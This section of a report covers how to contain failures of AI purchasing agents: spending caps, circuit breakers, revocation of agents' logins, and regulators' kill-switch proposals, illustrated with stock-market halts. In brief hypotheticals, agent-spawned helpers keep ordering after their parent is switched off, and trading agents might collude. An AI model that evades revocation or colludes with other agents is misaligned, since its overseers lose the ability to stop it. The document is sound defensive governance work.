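With a shared cap of $40,000 a day, the agents stop after 24 minutes, even if no one has noticed the failure. If they have already spent $25,000 on good orders that day, they stop after nine minutes. As with a single agent's budget, the gate must reserve money from the cap as it checks each order. The cap must count orders rather than payments, because agents buying on thirty-day terms could order for a month before the first payment counted towards it.

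A cap does little against a slow failure. If the agents normally spend $25,000 a day and a fault raises this to $38,000, they never reach the cap. After 20 working days, they have spent an extra $260,000, nearly as much as in the three-hour failure. The company would have to find this fault by sampling orders or comparing stock with sales.

The formula gives the amount committed, which can differ greatly from the amount lost. If suppliers refund 90% of the price, the retailer loses $30,000 of the $300,000 it committed, plus handling costs. But the formula leaves out suppliers' losses and any commitments without a price, such as a promise to buy from only one supplier.

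### The parts of a containment system

Caps are one of several controls that can contain a failure, and each can also stop good orders.

| Control | What triggers it | Who can operate it | Harm from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cap | Total orders reach a set sum | The company, through its approval gate | Good orders wait until a person raises the cap |
| Rate limit | Too many orders, or too much spending, in an hour | The buyer, or a supplier for the orders it accepts | Urgent orders wait in a queue |
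| Circuit breaker | An unusual measurement, such as three times the normal number of orders | The company, a marketplace or a payment company | Sound agents stop along with faulty ones |
| Delayed settlement | Every payment, or only unusual ones | The payer, or its bank if they have agreed on this | Suppliers get their money late |
| Cancellation window | The buyer cancels within an agreed time | The buyer, if the supplier has accepted this term | The supplier loses a good sale and the capacity it reserved |
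| Revocation | A person or a circuit breaker withdraws an agent's authority | Whoever issued the agent's logins and keys | Tasks stop halfway, perhaps after an order but before its delivery is arranged |
| Manual operation | The company has switched its agents off | Trained staff | Orders take longer and cost more to place |

A rate limit slows a failure and gives people time to react. If the retailer limited the fifty agents' combined spending to $10,000 an hour, they could spend only $30,000 in three hours. A genuine rush of $60,000 in orders would take six hours to place, so the retailer might reserve part of the hourly limit for urgent orders.

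A circuit breaker can respond to signs of trouble that a spending limit misses, such as a jump in cancellations or many agents suddenly ordering the same item. Its threshold is hard to choose because normal activity can also trigger it. If 1% of normal hours look unusual enough to do so, a company with 2,000 working hours a year will have about 20 needless halts. Suppose each halt costs $1,000, for a total of $20,000 a year, and that in a real failure the breaker cuts the time to halt from three hours to one, which prevents $200,000 in bad orders. If 90% of that money would have been refunded anyway, the breaker saves $20,000 per failure, so it pays for itself only if the company has at least one such failure a year.

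The circuit breaker must be able to block orders without the agents' cooperation, which Knight Capital's account limit could not do. After a halt, the company can let a few orders through and have a person check them before it restarts the rest. An automatic restart the next morning would let an undiagnosed fault use up another day's cap.

Delayed settlement means holding a payment for a time after the company approves it. This can keep money from reaching a criminal's account, but it doesn't cancel the order, and the buyer still owes the supplier for the goods.

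A cancellation window lets the buyer undo an order. Reid and colleagues list such windows among the possible controls for errors that pass between agents, along with checkpoints that return an agent to an earlier state. Restoring the agent's notes doesn't recall tyres that have already shipped, so a purchasing agent also needs the supplier's agreement. If the retailer can cancel any order free of charge within two hours, and cancels as soon as it halts the agents after three hours, only the first hour's $100,000 in orders remains binding, and a three-hour window would cover that too.

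Suppliers have reason to charge for this, because a buyer's agent could otherwise reserve tyres from three suppliers and cancel two of the orders. Windows also delay orders along a supply chain. If three companies in a row each wait 24 hours before passing an order on, the company after them learns of the demand three days late. Longer lead times make orders fluctuate more.

Revoking an agent's authority is harder if it has created helpers. Reid and colleagues say a helper should generally receive only part of its parent's permissions, and they warn that agents tend to assume another agent's request has approval. A helper with its own login could therefore keep ordering after the company has switched its parent off. Stephen T, an individual, raised this problem in a response to the Financial Stability Board's draft guide for financial institutions, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption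 of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). He wants firms to have a time limit for full deactivation and to practise it regularly. Deactivation would have to cover the agent's open sessions, its access to tools and its helpers' logins. He cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 34% of 230 US banking professionals named procedures for switching models off as the area where their institution was least prepared for AI risk.

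Short-lived logins make revocation more reliable. If every login expires after ten minutes and the company stops renewing them, even a forgotten helper stops within ten minutes, though fifty agents could spend about $17,000 in that time. But a fault in the renewal system stops every agent. Signed mandates also need to expire quickly, because a supplier that doesn't check for revocations may accept one until it expires.

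Once the agents are off, a person has to buy the tyres. She needs a current list of open orders, a phone number for each supplier and enough practice to place orders herself. Banks face the same problem on a larger scale. In her June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, as in a Ukrainian programme from 2022. She also asks whether key firms need completely separate backup systems. For a small company, an up-to-date spreadsheet that the agents can't edit may be enough.

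### What happened when stock exchanges halted trading

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Under a separate rule, each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and trading in that share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

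A pause gives traders time to find out whether prices are falling for a reason, and gives buyers time to return. It can be very short. During the flash crash of 2010, an exchange paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and prices then steadied and began to recover.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, by up to five percentage points. A working group of exchanges and trading firms nevertheless concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Nobody can know how far the index would have fallen without the halts, and some members of the group ran the exchanges that had imposed them.

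China fared much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so once the first pause ended, traders had good reason to sell before the market closed.

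Halts in individual shares can also cause trouble elsewhere in the market. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Trading in some of those shares was also interrupted, so traders struggled to value the funds, and some funds sold for much less than their holdings were worth.

Purchasing could have its own magnet effect. If a marketplace announced that it would pause tyre sales after 10,000 tyres in a day, buyers' agents might rush to order as the total approached that limit. Giving each buyer a fixed share of the total would remove the reason to rush. Tyre sales would also be harder to halt than share trading, because companies order tyres by email, through web shops and on marketplaces, with no shared way to stop all the orders at once.

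### When the halt itself spreads

Stopping every agent can cause a shortage and then a surge in orders. Suppose the retailer stops all its agents for a few days, including the one that pays invoices. A supplier that is owed $40,000 can't pay for its own materials. The supplier's credit agent detects the overdue invoice and stops all deliveries to the retailer, including those for valid orders placed before the fault. When the retailer restarts its agents, they detect low stock and order extra.

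Halts can spread much as errors do. If each frozen company causes, on average, more than one other to freeze, the number of frozen companies tends to grow. Even a repair can cause a shutdown. Breeden mentions the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disrupted firms in 2024.

The retailer could avoid much of this by stopping new orders while still paying for goods that its warehouse has received. This requires separate logins for ordering and paying. If the fault may have changed suppliers' bank details, the retailer has to stop payments too. A person should then phone each supplier to confirm the account and say when the money will arrive. The retailer could also send suppliers' agents a structured notice listing which orders are on hold, which are still valid and which invoices it will pay.

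The restart also needs a plan. If the retailer released three days of waiting orders at once, it might trip its suppliers' circuit breakers. Some orders would be out of date, and others might duplicate purchases that staff had made by phone. It would be safer to discard the waiting orders, recalculate what the company needs and restart a few agents at a time.

### Who can impose each control

The three governance settings determine how much of this a company can do without anyone's permission.

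| Control | Company can act alone | Needs an agreement with partners | Needs public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cap | For all its own agents | For each buyer, or all buyers, on a marketplace | For everything an agent buys through any payment company |
| Circuit breaker | Stops the orders it sends or accepts | Pauses one product or participant for everybody | Stops a whole market |
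| Undoing an order | Holds an order before sending it | Free cancellation for an agreed time | A cancellation message that strangers' agents recognise |
| Revocation | Withdraws logins and keys it issued | Partners stop accepting the agent within an agreed time | A public list of agents that have lost their authority |
| Manual operation | Trains staff and keeps its own records | Named contacts and an emergency order form | Payment and identity systems that also work for people |

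A company that runs every agent in a system, an arrangement called singular governance, can impose any control and practise using it. Most systems of connected agents are probably still run this way. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected several agents. Agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. These companies can install caps and off switches before their agents start trading with other firms' agents.

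In the federated setting, companies run their agents under shared rules, and the bicycle maker needs its partners' agreement for anything that affects them. A supply contract could allow free cancellation for 24 hours, require the supplier to acknowledge a halt within 30 minutes and list the payments that continue. The bicycle maker can negotiate these terms with little effort before a failure, but may be unable to get them once one has begun.

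A marketplace can also see buyers' combined orders, which individual buyers can't. If the forty bicycle makers all ordered through the same marketplace, it could detect the 12,000 extra tyres and ask a few buyers why they needed them. Competitors might break competition law by sharing their order plans directly, so it would be safer for the marketplace to publish only a total. The marketplace would still miss orders placed elsewhere.

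In open environments, where no common authority exists, the bicycle maker can stop its own agent and refuse a stranger's orders, but it can't stop the stranger's agent. Reid and colleagues point out that, for some risks, nobody is currently in a position to act.

Payment systems could fill part of this gap, because most purchases eventually go through a bank or card network. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton suggests registering the accounts and digital wallets that agents control and limiting what each may spend. Payment companies would flag unusual activity, and authorities could cut off an agent's access to money in an emergency. Denton, who is not speaking for the Bank, argues that regulators could relax these measures if agents turn out to be safer than people fear. Agents could avoid some of the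 measures by paying in cryptocurrency, although he expects authorities to keep some control where people exchange it for ordinary money.

These measures would work better when agents pay immediately than when they buy on credit. If the bicycle maker's agent orders 12,000 tyres on thirty-day terms, cutting off its payments doesn't stop the supplier from making the tyres. Spending limits also don't prevent small mistakes. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation.

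A public control can also stop a company's agent even when the company has done nothing wrong. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions already restrict third parties' automated access to customer accounts. A company that relies on this access needs another way to pay its suppliers.

### What central banks and regulators propose

Officials have so far concentrated on finance. In a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 29 June 2026, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* describes the Bank as exploring the idea. Breeden's speech didn't specify a threshold for such a halt or who would order it.

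Breeden left most questions about payments open, including how a customer can securely consent to many purchases at once, who bears the loss from a mistaken purchase, and how to stop AI firms and payment companies from building incompatible systems. Since she doesn't expect people to be able to check every action, she said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. The Bank is also leading work on new UK retail payment infrastructure that should support purchases by agents.

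The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its draft in the same month. The draft gives financial institutions 12 practices to choose from and says they are not an international standard. One is to match human oversight to a system's risk and autonomy. Others deal with adding AI failures to cybersecurity exercises and with dependence on a few technology suppliers. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the limits of human review at scale shaped the draft's advice on oversight.

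The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents than the draft. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. It also drops the draft's advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final version's warning that highly autonomous agents may cause "disruption to connected systems". An approval trigger helps limit such disruption only if it takes into account what other agents are doing. A trigger that checks each order separately would have let through all forty of the bicycle makers' orders.

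Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026), which isn't limited to finance, advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can do and to define checkpoints that require a person's approval. Reid and colleagues list it among reputable guides to governing single agents, which they treat as the starting point for systems of several agents.

The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has written that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come before formal rules (quoted in The Straits Times, *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*). The Bank is working on this with the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Their Project Logos puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets, and Breeden hopes such simulations will show which features of an agent's design lead to herding.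 *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee warned in November that trading agents could also collude.

The authorities may still have time to run tests. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee thinks agents have a limited role in the most important financial functions for now, and it wants safeguards to grow as agents gain authority.

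Evidence from real failures should also improve. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, and that it plans a framework for the identity and delegated authority of agents in finance. The reporting rules apply only to financial firms that the FCA regulates, so a bicycle maker whose circuit breaker stopped an order for 12,000 tyres would not have to report the incident.
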